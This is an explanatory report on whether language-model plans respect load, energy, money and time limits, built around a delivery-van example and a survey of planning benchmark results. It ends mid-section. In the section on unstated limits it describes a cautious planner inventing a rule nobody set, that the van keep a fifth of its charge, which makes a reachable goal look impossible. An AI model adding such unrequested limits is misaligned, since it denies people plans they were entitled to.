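# Do AI-generated plans respect physical and resource limits?

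## What makes a plan feasible

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. For about fifty years, specialised programs did this by searching for plans inside a formal description that an engineer had written by hand. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, now write plans as well, for robots, delivery rounds, satellites, building projects and field operations. They can start from a request in ordinary language, and their plans usually read well, but a plan that reads well may still be impossible to carry out. A plan fails if one of its steps cannot happen when its turn comes, or if it needs more carrying capacity, energy, money, materials or time than is available. Readers can easily miss either fault, because finding it often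 takes a calculation that nobody has done.

A small delivery problem introduces the vocabulary. An electric van must deliver three loads from a depot: 500 kg to customer A, 400 kg to customer B and 300 kg to customer C. It carries at most 800 kg, and loads cannot be split. The battery holds 60 kWh and is full in the morning. The van drives at a steady 50 km/h and uses 0.25 kWh per kilometre. The only charger is at the depot and delivers 11 kW. Unloading takes 15 minutes per customer, and the van must be back at the depot within 8 hours. The depot is 60 km from A, 80 km from B and 70 km from C. A is 50 km from B and 90 km from C, and B is 40 km from C.

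### States, actions and preconditions

A state describes everything that matters to the plan at one moment. For the van, that means where it is, which loads are aboard, which have arrived, how much charge is left and what time it is. An action turns one state into another. Its precondition is what must be true before it can happen, and its effect is what it changes. To drive from B to C, the van must be at B with at least 10 kWh in the battery. The drive takes 48 minutes, uses 10 kWh and leaves the van at C. Attempting an action whose precondition does not hold is a precondition violation.

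This scheme goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote in 1971. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, also uses it. Drew McDermott released PDDL in 1998, and it became the standard formal language for planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains that a PDDL description has two parts. The domain file lists the types of object, the relations they can stand in and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A single domain file for delivery vans can be reused with a new task file for each delivery day.

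In the older style of PDDL, a truck's fuel might be recorded only as full, half or empty. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes the extension that added numbers and durations for a planning competition held in 2002. Its drive action has a precondition that compares the vehicle's fuel level with the fuel the leg requires, and an effect that subtracts that fuel. Another example, a planetary rover, closely resembles the van. It can recharge only at a sunlit spot, and it gains energy at a fixed rate for as long as the recharge lasts. The model is deliberately cautious. It subtracts the energy for a drive when the drive starts and adds the energy from a recharge only when the recharge ends, so two simultaneous activities cannot both use the same kilowatt-hour.

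### Resources and capacities

Resources such as fuel and cranes run short in different ways. Bedrax-Weiss, McGann and Ramakrishnan classified them in *Formalizing Resources for Planning*, for planning work at NASA's Ames Research Center. A consumable resource only decreases, like fuel on a route without filling stations or money in a fixed budget. A replenishable resource can be restored by some action, like a van's battery that can be recharged at its base. A reusable resource, such as a crane, a worker or a seat, is available again in full after the action that used it. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* describes such a resource as "borrowed" by the action.

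Capacity is the most that something can hold or supply at once, and one object can have several capacities. In the NASA classification, a cargo bay has limits on both weight and volume, and different items use up the two in different proportions. Capacity can also change over time, as when a battery holds less charge with age.

For a consumable resource the check is a running total against the starting stock. For a reusable one the total is nearly irrelevant, and what counts is the use at each moment. Artigues, Hartmann and Vanhoucke (2025), in *Fifty years of research on resource-constrained project scheduling explored from different perspectives*, write the limit like this:

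$$\sum_{i \in A(t)} b_{ik} \le B_k \quad \text{for every resource } k \text{ and every time } t$$

Here $A(t)$ is the set of activities in progress at time $t$, $b_{ik}$ is the amount of resource $k$ that activity $i$ occupies, and $B_k$ is the total amount available. In their example from aircraft assembly, a riveting job on the fuselage needs two technicians and 5 m² of floor for two hours. A team of five technicians can run two such jobs at once, unless both need the same 5 m² zone. A schedule with ten riveting jobs may be feasible, but not if three of them overlap, because three jobs need six technicians.

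### Feasible, valid, good, safe

Write a plan as a list of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Let $s_0$ be the initial state and $s_i$ the state that results from carrying out $a_i$ in $s_{i-1}$. The plan is feasible if

$$s_{i-1} \models \mathrm{pre}(a_i) \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 \le r_k(t) \le C_k \ \text{ for every } k \text{ and } t.$$

The sign $\models$ means "satisfies", $r_k(t)$ is the level of resource $k$ at time $t$ (such as charge in the battery, kilograms aboard, or technicians at work), and $C_k$ is its capacity. A deadline can be written the same way, with elapsed time as the level. All of these are hard constraints, which no acceptable plan may break.

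A valid plan is a feasible plan that also reaches the goal, so that $s_n \models G$. Fox and Long draw the same distinction, calling a plan "executable" if every step can happen and "valid" if it also reaches the goal. For example, the van can deliver A's load and return in 2 hours 39 minutes using 30 kWh. That plan is feasible but not valid, because B and C receive nothing.

Whether a valid plan is good depends on someone's preferences. PDDL2.1 lets the person writing a planning problem express these as a metric, such as total fuel used, or a sum that counts the car's fuel double and the truck's once. The best plan for the same start and goal can change with the metric. A metric can also reveal a missing constraint in the model. Fox and Long point out that if the metric rewards having more fuel in the tank, refuelling carries no penalty, and the tank has no specified capacity, then no best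 plan exists, because refuelling again always improves the score.

Safety is a separate judgment about whether a plan could cause harm. A valid, low-cost plan can still send a driver over an icy pass at night and leave the battery empty on arrival. The formula above excludes such a plan only if someone has written the hazard down as a constraint. It also doesn't catch latent failures, which are errors that stop no step but spoil the result later. For example, frozen fish may arrive on schedule but have to be thrown away because it thawed in the van during a long charge.

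Papers draw these distinctions differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Some use "feasible" for what this report calls a valid plan. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models on engineering problems, counts a solution as feasible only if it meets every mandatory requirement for use in a real system, including safety limits and procedural rules. A low feasibility rate under that definition does not necessarily mean that the plans are physically impossible.

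### The van's day

The van can't visit A, B and C in a single loop from the depot, because it would have to leave with 1,200 kg aboard, 50% more than it can carry. The loop is feasible in other respects. It is 220 km long and uses 55 kWh, which the battery can supply, and the van would be back in just over five hours.

The loads need at least two trips because A and B together weigh 900 kg and cannot share one. The shortest permitted split sends A out alone (120 km) and then B with C (190 km). The total of 310 km takes 77.5 kWh, which is 17.5 kWh more than a full battery holds. If the driver starts the second trip without recharging, the van delivers all three loads, but its battery reaches zero at C, leaving it stuck 70 km from home.

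In the repaired plan, the van charges 17.5 kWh at the depot between trips, which takes 1.59 hours at 11 kW. With 6.2 hours of driving and 0.75 hours of unloading, the day takes 8.54 hours, and the van is more than half an hour late.

| Draft | Heaviest load | Distance | Energy | Time | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loop | 1,200 kg | 220 km | 55 kWh | 5.15 h | payload |
| A, then B with C, no charging | 700 kg | 310 km | 77.5 kWh | 6.95 h | battery |
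| Same trips, 11 kW charger | 700 kg | 310 km | 77.5 kWh | 8.54 h | deadline |
| Same trips, 22 kW charger | 700 kg | 310 km | 77.5 kWh | 7.75 h | none |

Each repair fixed the previous violation and caused the next one. The payload, battery and deadline limits are linked, because splitting the load adds distance, the extra distance uses energy, and replacing that energy takes time at the charger. Someone who fixes only the latest violation can repeat this cycle indefinitely, cutting the charging time to meet the deadline and then running out of battery again.

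Changing the plan wouldn't help here because the goal itself is impossible. When one plan is infeasible, another may still work, but a goal is impossible only if no feasible plan can reach it under the given limits. Showing that a goal is impossible therefore means ruling out every alternative. Besides the 310 km split, the van could take B alone and A with C (380 km, 11.5 hours with charging) or make three separate trips (420 km, 13.2 hours). Detours would only make these routes longer. Since the shortest option already overruns, all of them do.

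The van can deliver any two of the three loads within the day. It can deliver all three if the deadline is 33 minutes later, or if the depot gets a charger of about 16.7 kW or more. With a 22 kW charger, the day takes 7.75 hours and the plan is valid, but the van returns with an empty battery. The driver could use the spare quarter of an hour to charge another 5.6 kWh and return later with some charge in reserve. Both plans are valid, and which is better depends on how the metric weighs return time against remaining charge.

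### Limits that nobody wrote down

The constraints so far were all stated in the task text. Real tasks also have unstated constraints, which the planner must infer. The van's description gives no volume for the loads, no opening hours for the customers and no time for loading at the depot. If the first loading takes 20 minutes of the shift, the van returns late even under the plan with the 22 kW charger. The arithmetic in the table would still be correct, but it leaves out the loading time.

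A planner can also infer constraints that the task doesn't contain. Zhou and colleagues list over-constraining, where added restrictions remove every feasible solution, among the typical errors in engineering answers. For example, a cautious planner might decide that the van should always return with a fifth of its charge. With the 22 kW charger, that rule lengthens the day to 8.29 hours and makes a goal that the van could reach appear impossible. They also list the opposite fault, altering key data. An answer that assumes a 22 kW charger without saying so, when the task specifies 11 kW, solves a different problem.

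### Who or what can certify a plan

A validator is a program that executes a plan step by step against a formal model and reports the first broken rule. The 2002 planning competition produced some 5,000 plans, far too many to check by hand. The standard validator for PDDL is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). Given a PDDL model of the van and the plan without charging, VAL would stop at the drive from C to the depot, because that drive needs 17.5 kWh and the battery is empty. VAL can also advise which condition must hold for the step to go through, but it does not check how a repair would interact with the rest of the plan. Its advice to find 17.5 kWh would be accurate, but following it would lead to the missed deadline.

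When a level changes continuously, checking it only at the start and end of an action can miss a violation. Howey and colleagues give the example of the condition $t^4 - 3t + 1 > 0$ for times between 0 and 3. It holds at both ends, where the expression equals 1 and 73, but fails at $t = 1$, where it equals −1. A battery's charge can fall below its minimum during an action in the same way, a problem the group encountered when planning operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2. VAL therefore calculates where such curves cross the limit.

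A validator's approval means the plan works in the model, to within a numerical tolerance. If the model has the wrong payload, the driver can't rely on that approval.

A solver is a program that searches for a plan or schedule satisfying given constraints. A sound solver returns only valid plans. A complete solver finds a plan whenever one exists, so it proves a goal impossible in that model if it finishes its search without finding a plan, but not if it runs out of time. Finding a plan or proving that none exists is much harder than checking a finished plan. Fox and Long cite a proof by Malte Helmert that planning with numbers is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine whether a plan exists for every such problem, whereas checking a plan is usually manageable. In project scheduling, finding the shortest possible schedule is easy without resource limits and very hard with them.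 Artigues and colleagues mention problems with only 60 activities that exact solvers have failed to solve for almost thirty years. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. A validator therefore needs to check their plans, and a model's failure to find a plan is not evidence that none exists.

A simulator runs the plan in a more detailed imitation of the world, where a loaded van might use more energy uphill or in the cold. A digital twin simulates one particular machine or system, and operators use it to test commands before sending them to the real one. Simulation can expose faults that a simple formal model cannot represent, but a successful run shows only that the plan worked under the conditions tested.

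An LLM judge is a language model asked to assess an answer or a plan. It can read the request as written, without a formal model, so it may well point out that nobody has asked when customer B closes. But its verdict isn't guaranteed to be correct, even on the arithmetic. In Zhou and colleagues' system, one language-model agent compares the mathematical model with the original problem, a solver computes the result, and another language-model agent grades the whole.

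Human reviewers can easily overlook a missing precondition in a long plan because, as Howey and colleagues observe, the surrounding actions can hide even a simple failure. They can, however, certify that the constraints and the goal are the right ones. Some goals are political, ambiguous, secret or liable to change, and cannot be expressed in any planning language. A human with enough authority can also change the problem by buying the faster charger, paying for 33 minutes of overtime, or calling customer A to offer Thursday.

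## Formally checked planning problems

The most direct way to measure how often a language model writes feasible plans is to give it a problem already written in PDDL and run a validator on its answer. The model receives the domain and task files, or an English translation of them, which give every rule and object, the initial state and the goal. It writes the whole plan in one go, and the task counts as solved only if the plan passes the validator.

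Blocksworld, the most common of these problems, has a robot arm that moves blocks one at a time. Suppose a red block stands on a blue one and the goal is to swap them. This takes four steps: take red off blue, put red down, pick up blue, and stack blue on red. If a model leaves out the second step, its plan is infeasible, because the arm must be empty to pick up a block. If the plan ends after the second step, it is feasible but not valid, because the blocks haven't been swapped. Both plans score zero, and an unusual plan that works scores the same as the obvious one. Nobody has to grade the answers, and researchers can generate new tasks of any size.

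### From PlanBench to o1

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench, the first widely used test of this kind, in 2022. Corrêa and colleagues point out that its Blocksworld tasks are small, with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. The language models of the time still could not solve them reliably. PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under different names. In 2024 Valmeekam's group tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks.

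Results on Blocksworld overstate how well models plan in some other domains. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward, a classical planner, on 93 problems from five domains. The best models, o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, both solved every Blocksworld and elevator problem but only 63% of the whole set, while Fast Downward solved 98%. In Tidybot, where robots clear up a house and objects block one another, each of these two models solved one problem out of 19.

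Goebel and Zips also counted how many steps of each plan would run before one broke a rule. In Barman, a robot bartender has to keep track of which glasses are clean and what it is holding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Barman plans averaged 100 steps, of which about 21 ran before a precondition failed. In Satellite, which involves pointing and calibrating space cameras, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote plans averaging 23.6 steps, of which 23.1 could run, yet it solved only 45% of the problems. Most of its failed plans seem to have been feasible, or nearly so, but fell short of the goal.

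### Eight domains, 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues used a much harder test. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans run past 1,000 steps. The prompt contained the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. VAL checked every plan.

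For comparison, the group ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a standard baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The table gives the number of tasks solved. For the two language models, the figure after the slash is the number solved when random strings replace all the names, which does not affect the planners.

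| Domain | Task | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | restack blocks | 28 | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 18 | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile | paint a floor pattern | 10 | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic | run an elevator | 45 | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers | sample, photograph and transmit | 34 | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
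| Sokoban | push boxes onto targets | 21 | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner | collect spanners, tighten nuts | 15 | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport | deliver packages by road | 33 | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| All (360) | | 204 | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the 360 tasks, slightly more than the best classical planner. Language models have improved steeply over a few years. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Given that trend, models released since then would probably score at least as well as the best of these.

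Some valid plans were also very long, including a 1,729-step elevator plan by GPT-5. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time, independently, would complete a plan of that length in only about 18% of attempts, since $0.999^{1729} \approx 0.18$. Models that write such plans must track the state very accurately, at least in domains with a repetitive pattern.

Still, a language model can be riskier to use than a planner with the same score. When a classical planner fails here, it has run out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model that fails will often return a plan anyway. Without VAL, a user of Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't have told its 245 valid plans from its output on the other 115 tasks. The study counts only valid plans, so it doesn't show how many of those 115 failures contained an impossible step and how many only missed the goal.

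### Where the models win and lose

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners in Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Spanner. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often followed the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal. This strategy wastes moves, but it always works, and the test accepts any valid plan.

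Rovers is the domain closest to a real operation. Up to 29 planetary rovers must travel between waypoints, collect soil and rock samples, take images and send the data back. The domain involves simple resource management, since a rover needs free storage before it can take a sample and must recalibrate its camera after each picture. The language models do worst relative to the planners in this domain. The best language model solved 16 of the 45 tasks, while the planner LAMA solved 34.

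The study can't establish that resource limits cause the models' failures. Corrêa and colleagues also class Transport as a logistics and resource problem, and there Gemini came within three tasks of LAMA. Rovers tasks are also demanding in other ways. They involve many vehicles at once, and LAMA's longest plan for one has 1,194 steps. Separating these causes would require testing versions of the same task with and without the storage limit, which the study did not do.

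### What scrambled names reveal

In ordinary Blocksworld, the arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and the block is clear and on the table. A scrambled version replaces the names with meaningless ones, so "action1" requires "predicate1", "predicate2" and "predicate3". Every plan for one version translates word for word into a plan for the other, so a drop in score on the scrambled version measures how much the model was relying on what the words mean rather than on the rules it was given.

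GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solved tasks under scrambling, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lost 41%, falling from 157 to 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. This looks like strong evidence that Gemini reasoned from the rules alone, although it may have drawn on memories of similar tasks when it recognised a puzzle. Its visible reasoning traces show that it frequently did recognise the puzzle, identifying Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport by their structure, but never the other four domains.

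The results by domain suggest that recognition wasn't decisive, since scrambling the names didn't hurt Gemini more in the four domains it failed to recognise. It lost seven tasks there and a net seven in the domains it recognised. These differences are small, and the scores are noisy because each task was attempted only once. Gemini did better at Transport with scrambled names than with real ones, and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained ten tasks in Spanner when the names were scrambled. The same noise makes it hard to treat Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead over Scorpion Maidu as a real difference in ability.

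In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) scrambled the names gradually, giving Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model from Alibaba, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names replaced. The share of valid plans was 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0%, respectively. With only 40 tasks the margins of error are wide, but the overall decline is clear enough. The model never declined to answer, but with names replaced, more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions.

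People rarely give their vehicles and actions random names, so scores on problems with ordinary names better indicate how well a model will plan familiar tasks. Scores on problems with scrambled names are more relevant to tasks with unusual vocabulary, such as a factory's internal codes for its machines and parts.

Scrambling also made Gemini 3.1 Pro reason for longer, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments). Even without scrambling, DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run, while the classical planners ran on one processor core and typically finished in seconds. Anyone who already has the PDDL files would do better to use a planner, which needs less computing power and returns only valid plans. The tests are therefore useful mainly for what they suggest about settings where no formal description exists.

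### Adding rules to familiar puzzles

Plans usually have to respect rules beyond the basic mechanics of a problem. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator that adds such rules to existing problems and translates the result into English. In one example, an agent moving through rooms must reach a red ball, which normally takes four actions. Three added rules raise that to 14: a green door must stay locked, the agent must be in room 1 at some point, and a purple box must be in room 3 then or later.

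Three models each failed this problem differently. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up the purple box without facing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put the box down while facing a door, where there was no free space. DeepSeek-R1 never took the box to room 3. R1's mistake broke one of the added rules. The other two violated preconditions, so extra rules can also cause errors in the basic mechanics.

Mantenoglou and colleagues tested these three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several models without extended reasoning in five environments, with one to ten rules. On Blocksworld, o3 solved 76% of the problems with one rule, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. These figures count only the shortest possible plans, which the prompt asked for. But even when any valid plan counted, most of the models failed more than half of the problems with ten rules. Some of the decline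 may be due to plan length rather than the number of rules, because the generator chooses rules that make the shortest plan longer.

Adding a single sentence to a planning problem can sharply lower a model's score. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one hand-written sentence, averaging about 16 words, to each of 100 Blocksworld problems. A typical one required the planner to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. The score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 98% to 59%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 91% to 54%.

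Length doesn't explain this drop, because Gemini 3 Flash still solved 97% of problems with 50 blocks when no sentence was added, compared with 42% when one was. With scrambled names, the rate fell from 88% to 25%. A likely reason is that the added sentence rules out the standard method, so the model has to work out a plan from the rules. The figures need some care because Huang and colleagues use "constraint" broadly. Some of their sentences change the initial state or the goal, and a few make a problem unsolvable.

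The same group also had the language model translate the English description into PDDL and left the search for a plan to a conventional planner. With the extra sentence that added a constraint, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 97% to 60%, almost the same drop as before. The constrained score rose to 74% when the model first wrote the PDDL without that sentence and then edited it, and to 76% when it could also fix reported errors. If the translation leaves out the rule about the yellow block, the planner's solution may break that rule.

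### Testing one step at a time

Whole-plan scores don't show which part of planning went wrong. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) divides planning into eight kinds of question, with 1,040 questions in total across 13 domains. One kind asks for every action possible in the current state, and another asks for everything a given action would change. Other kinds ask for the first step that fails in a faulty plan or for an action that can never become possible.

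The researchers tested 15 models on these questions: OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two GPT OSS models; DeepSeek's V3, a coding model and a version of R1; three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1; Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B; and two of IBM's Granite models. The best score for listing the possible actions was o1-preview's 44%. GPT-4o scored 25%.

That result is surprisingly poor for what looks like the most basic skill in planning, but the scoring was strict. Most of the states allow fewer than ten actions, and an answer got no credit if it left out a possible action or included an impossible one. With partial credit for incomplete lists, o1-preview would have scored 57%. The test also generally capped answers at 1,000 tokens, which probably lowered the scores of models that reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5% on this question, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length,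 scored 21%. Some other low scores may reflect errors in counting more than in planning. When o1-preview had to name the first step that fails, it was right only 26% of the time, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by exactly one step.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Monash University gave the same questions to newer open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026). With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-27B found the first broken step in 93.1% of faulty plans. It correctly listed all the possible actions in only 39.2% of cases, and when asked to name an action that can never become possible, it succeeded in 6.9%.

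Huang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the answers and found two separate abilities. The first, following the effects of particular actions, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, working out everything that could ever happen from a given state, improved little with either. The researchers did not test the large commercial models, which may not share this weakness. When asked to name an action that could never become possible, the models scored about 3% on average, compared with about 66% when they could choose from a list. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make models look much better at this task than they are.

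Language models can write valid plans hundreds of steps long even though they struggle to list every action possible at a single moment. A plan needs only one possible action at each step, so a model can overlook the others and still write a valid plan. But when a model tries to prove that a goal is impossible, overlooking a single action can make the conclusion wrong.

### What these tests leave out

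Corrêa and colleagues excluded numeric planning, where actions use up measured amounts, and temporal planning, where they take time, so their benchmark could not include the delivery van's payload, battery or deadline. A rover's storage in these tasks is either free or full, and it has no battery level. The 68% score measures how well the model put actions into a possible order, not how well it would add up kilowatt-hours. They also accepted plans of any length, and they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when a task requires the shortest plan.

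The prompts also contained every rule, and nothing outside the PDDL files affected the result, so models in these tests never had to infer an unstated constraint. Someone who asks a chatbot for a delivery plan usually mentions only a few of the preconditions that a PDDL file would list.

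## Problems with limits on load, materials, money and time

A plan can exceed a limit even when nothing is wrong with any single step. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample itinerary for three people visiting Nanjing for two days. Train tickets, car rides, hotel rooms, meals and an entrance fee come to 2,923 yuan. If the travellers had only 2,800 yuan, they could still afford any one item, but they would run out of money at the last one, the train home. A program checking the steps in order would stop there, although the obvious thing to change is the 882-yuan birthday dinner.

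A travel planner has to keep a running total and leave enough money for later steps, because whether the travellers can afford the train home depends on everything they have bought so far. In Blocksworld, a planner can tell whether the robot arm can pick up a block from a few facts about the current state. The travel planner also has to multiply each price by the right quantity, since the Nanjing trip needs three train tickets each way but only two hotel rooms and one car.

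### Materials

Li and Kingsford (2026), in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, reduced the problem to pouring liquids between vessels, as a laboratory does when it prepares a solution. Vessel $i$ contains $V_i$ litres, and liquid $k$ makes up the share $p_{ik}$ of that. The only action is to pour $v$ litres from vessel $i$ into vessel $j$, and its main precondition is that vessel $i$ holds that much. The pour lowers $V_i$ by $v$ and raises $V_j$ by the same amount. The share of liquid $k$ in vessel $j$ becomes

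$$p_{jk}^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_{jk} V_j + p_{ik} v}{V_j + v}.$$

The formula reflects that a pour from a mixture transfers every liquid in it. A validator recalculates each pour and compares the result with the goal. The amount of each liquid and the total volume in every target vessel must be within 0.05 litres of the goal. Targets range from 1 to 5 litres, so the tolerance is 1–5% of the target volume.

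In one problem, vessel 1 contains 40% liquid A and 60% liquid B, vessel 2 contains 70% A and 30% C, and vessel 3 contains pure C. The goal is 4 litres with 36.71% A, 26.67% B and 36.62% C. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the amounts to pour, then

$$0.4x_1 + 0.7x_2 = 1.468, \qquad 0.6x_1 = 1.067, \qquad 0.3x_2 + x_3 = 1.465.$$

The correct pours are about 1.78, 1.08 and 1.14 litres. In a failed attempt, an older model poured 2.67, 0.57 and 0.76 litres. That makes exactly 4 litres with the right share of A, but 40% of the mixture is B, which is half a litre too much. The plan was feasible because every vessel held enough for its pour, but the excess B made it invalid.

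In 136 of the 189 problems, linear equations like these give the amounts. In the other 53, the liquids must pass through an intermediate vessel. The plan must then specify both the mixture in that vessel and the amount to pour from it, so the equations multiply one unknown by another.

Li and Kingsford tested seven models with extended reasoning switched off. They compared an ordinary instruction to think step by step with a prompt based on means-ends analysis, a problem-solving method that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the early days of AI. The prompt tells the model to list the differences between the current state and the goal, pick one, and propose an action that would reduce it. If the amount to pour is unknown, finding it becomes a subgoal, and the model must solve the equation before proposing the pour. It then writes out the new contents of the vessels. The table shows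 the percentage of attempts that succeeded with each prompt.

| Model | Direct mixing (136) | Via an intermediate vessel (53) | All (189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.1 → 97.3 | 33.3 → 87.4 | 77.8 → 94.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.8 → 94.1 | 16.4 → 50.9 | 65.6 → 82.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.9 → 90.9 | 28.9 → 46.5 | 74.3 → 78.5 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 71.8 → 79.9 | 14.5 → 12.6 | 55.7 → 61.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.1 → 50.5 | 15.1 → 15.1 | 26.6 → 40.6 |
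| GPT-4o | 32.1 → 45.1 | 9.4 → 15.7 | 25.7 → 36.9 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 32.6 → 37.7 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 26.3 → 30.5 |

Prompting Claude Sonnet 4.6 to use means-ends analysis removed three quarters of its failures. This used roughly two to four times as many tokens as the ordinary prompt, but the extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain, because Sonnet solved 86.8% of the problems with the ordinary prompt even when the best of three attempts counted. Either half of the new prompt, the breakdown into subgoals or the written record of the vessels, alone brought Sonnet to about 91%. The benefit may be smaller for models with extended reasoning switched on, which might do some of this planning and tracking without being told.

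*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of planning, with 467 tasks of more than 30 types and all the necessary information in the prompt. In the material allocation tasks, the model must divide scarce supplies, such as office stock or disaster relief, while respecting priorities and guaranteed minimums. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 69.2% of these, compared with 63.2% of all tasks. Each type has only about 15 tasks on average, so a single task can change a type's score by around seven points.

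The remaining 30.8% may include plans that stay within the available resources but fail for other reasons. An LLM judge marks a task as solved only if the answer meets every item on a checklist, which can also cover the format and whether the plan is the best possible. GPT-5.4 met 92.4% of checklist items on average across all tasks, so even its failed answers met most items on average.

Zhao and colleagues' own example of a failure shows how easily a grader can lose a running total too. An assembly line has to finish six orders in three days, and raw material arrives each morning: 188 kg, 194 kg and 174 kg. A model's plan used 188 kg, 185 kg and 177 kg. The paper's error analysis calls the third day a violation because 177 is more than 174. But 9 kg were left over from the second day, and nothing in the task suggests that leftovers are lost. The right check compares all the material used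 so far with all the material delivered so far:

$$188 \le 188, \qquad 373 \le 382, \qquad 550 \le 556.$$

The plan finishes one order a batch short, though it never runs out of material. On the second night it leaves 9 kg of material and half an hour of machine time unused, exactly what one batch of another order needs. Making that batch then would have freed a slot on the third day for the missing batch.

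### Money and time

Travel planning became a popular test because a trip combines a budget with a timetable. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 travel requests, which language models had to plan for by searching databases of flights, restaurants and lodgings. GPT-4-Turbo met all the conditions on 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and on 4.4% when it received the relevant information in advance and only had to write the plan.

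Even with that help, only 25% of its plans for the hardest requests stayed within budget, the lowest pass rate for any condition. The next lowest was 30%, for the minimum number of nights that some lodgings require. Conditions that concern only one choice were easier to meet, and 78% of the plans respected the traveller's wishes about transport. The budgets were tight because Xie and colleagues based them on the cost of human-written plans.

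Scores have risen a lot since 2024. Zhao and colleagues report that a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family now passes 36% of the test requests, and 48% after training on 300 PlanningBench tasks. These figures may not be strictly comparable with the 2024 scores, since the test conditions could differ.

DeepPlanning, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is harder. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The itineraries are timed to the minute, and the agent has to look up opening hours, travel times and remaining seats. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting did best, with 35.0% of its itineraries and 54.2% of its shopping carts fully correct. Claude Opus 4.5 came second overall, with 22.7% and 45.0%. Newer models would probably do better.

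GPT-5.2 scored 88.5% on the part of the travel test that includes timing, opening hours and cost calculations. Most of its itineraries still failed, because a single overlap or wrong sum fails the whole plan. Scores also fell as trips grew from two days to seven.

Some of the failed plans were affordable and could have been carried out, because the travel score also penalises repetitive restaurants, and a shopping cart counts as correct only if it matches the single best combination of products. Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5. In the 80 travel runs, each of which could contain several errors, they counted 101 cases in which parts of the plan didn't fit together, such as overlapping activities, and 86 in which the plan broke a condition that the user hadn't mentioned.

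### Vehicles, machines and workers

Companies have used solvers for decades to plan delivery routes and factory schedules, so researchers can compare AI-generated plans with a reliable standard. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 business problems in plain English, 20 from each of ten areas. The models had one attempt at each problem and no solver. Gurobi, a commercial solver, had already found the best answer to every problem, so all of them were solvable.

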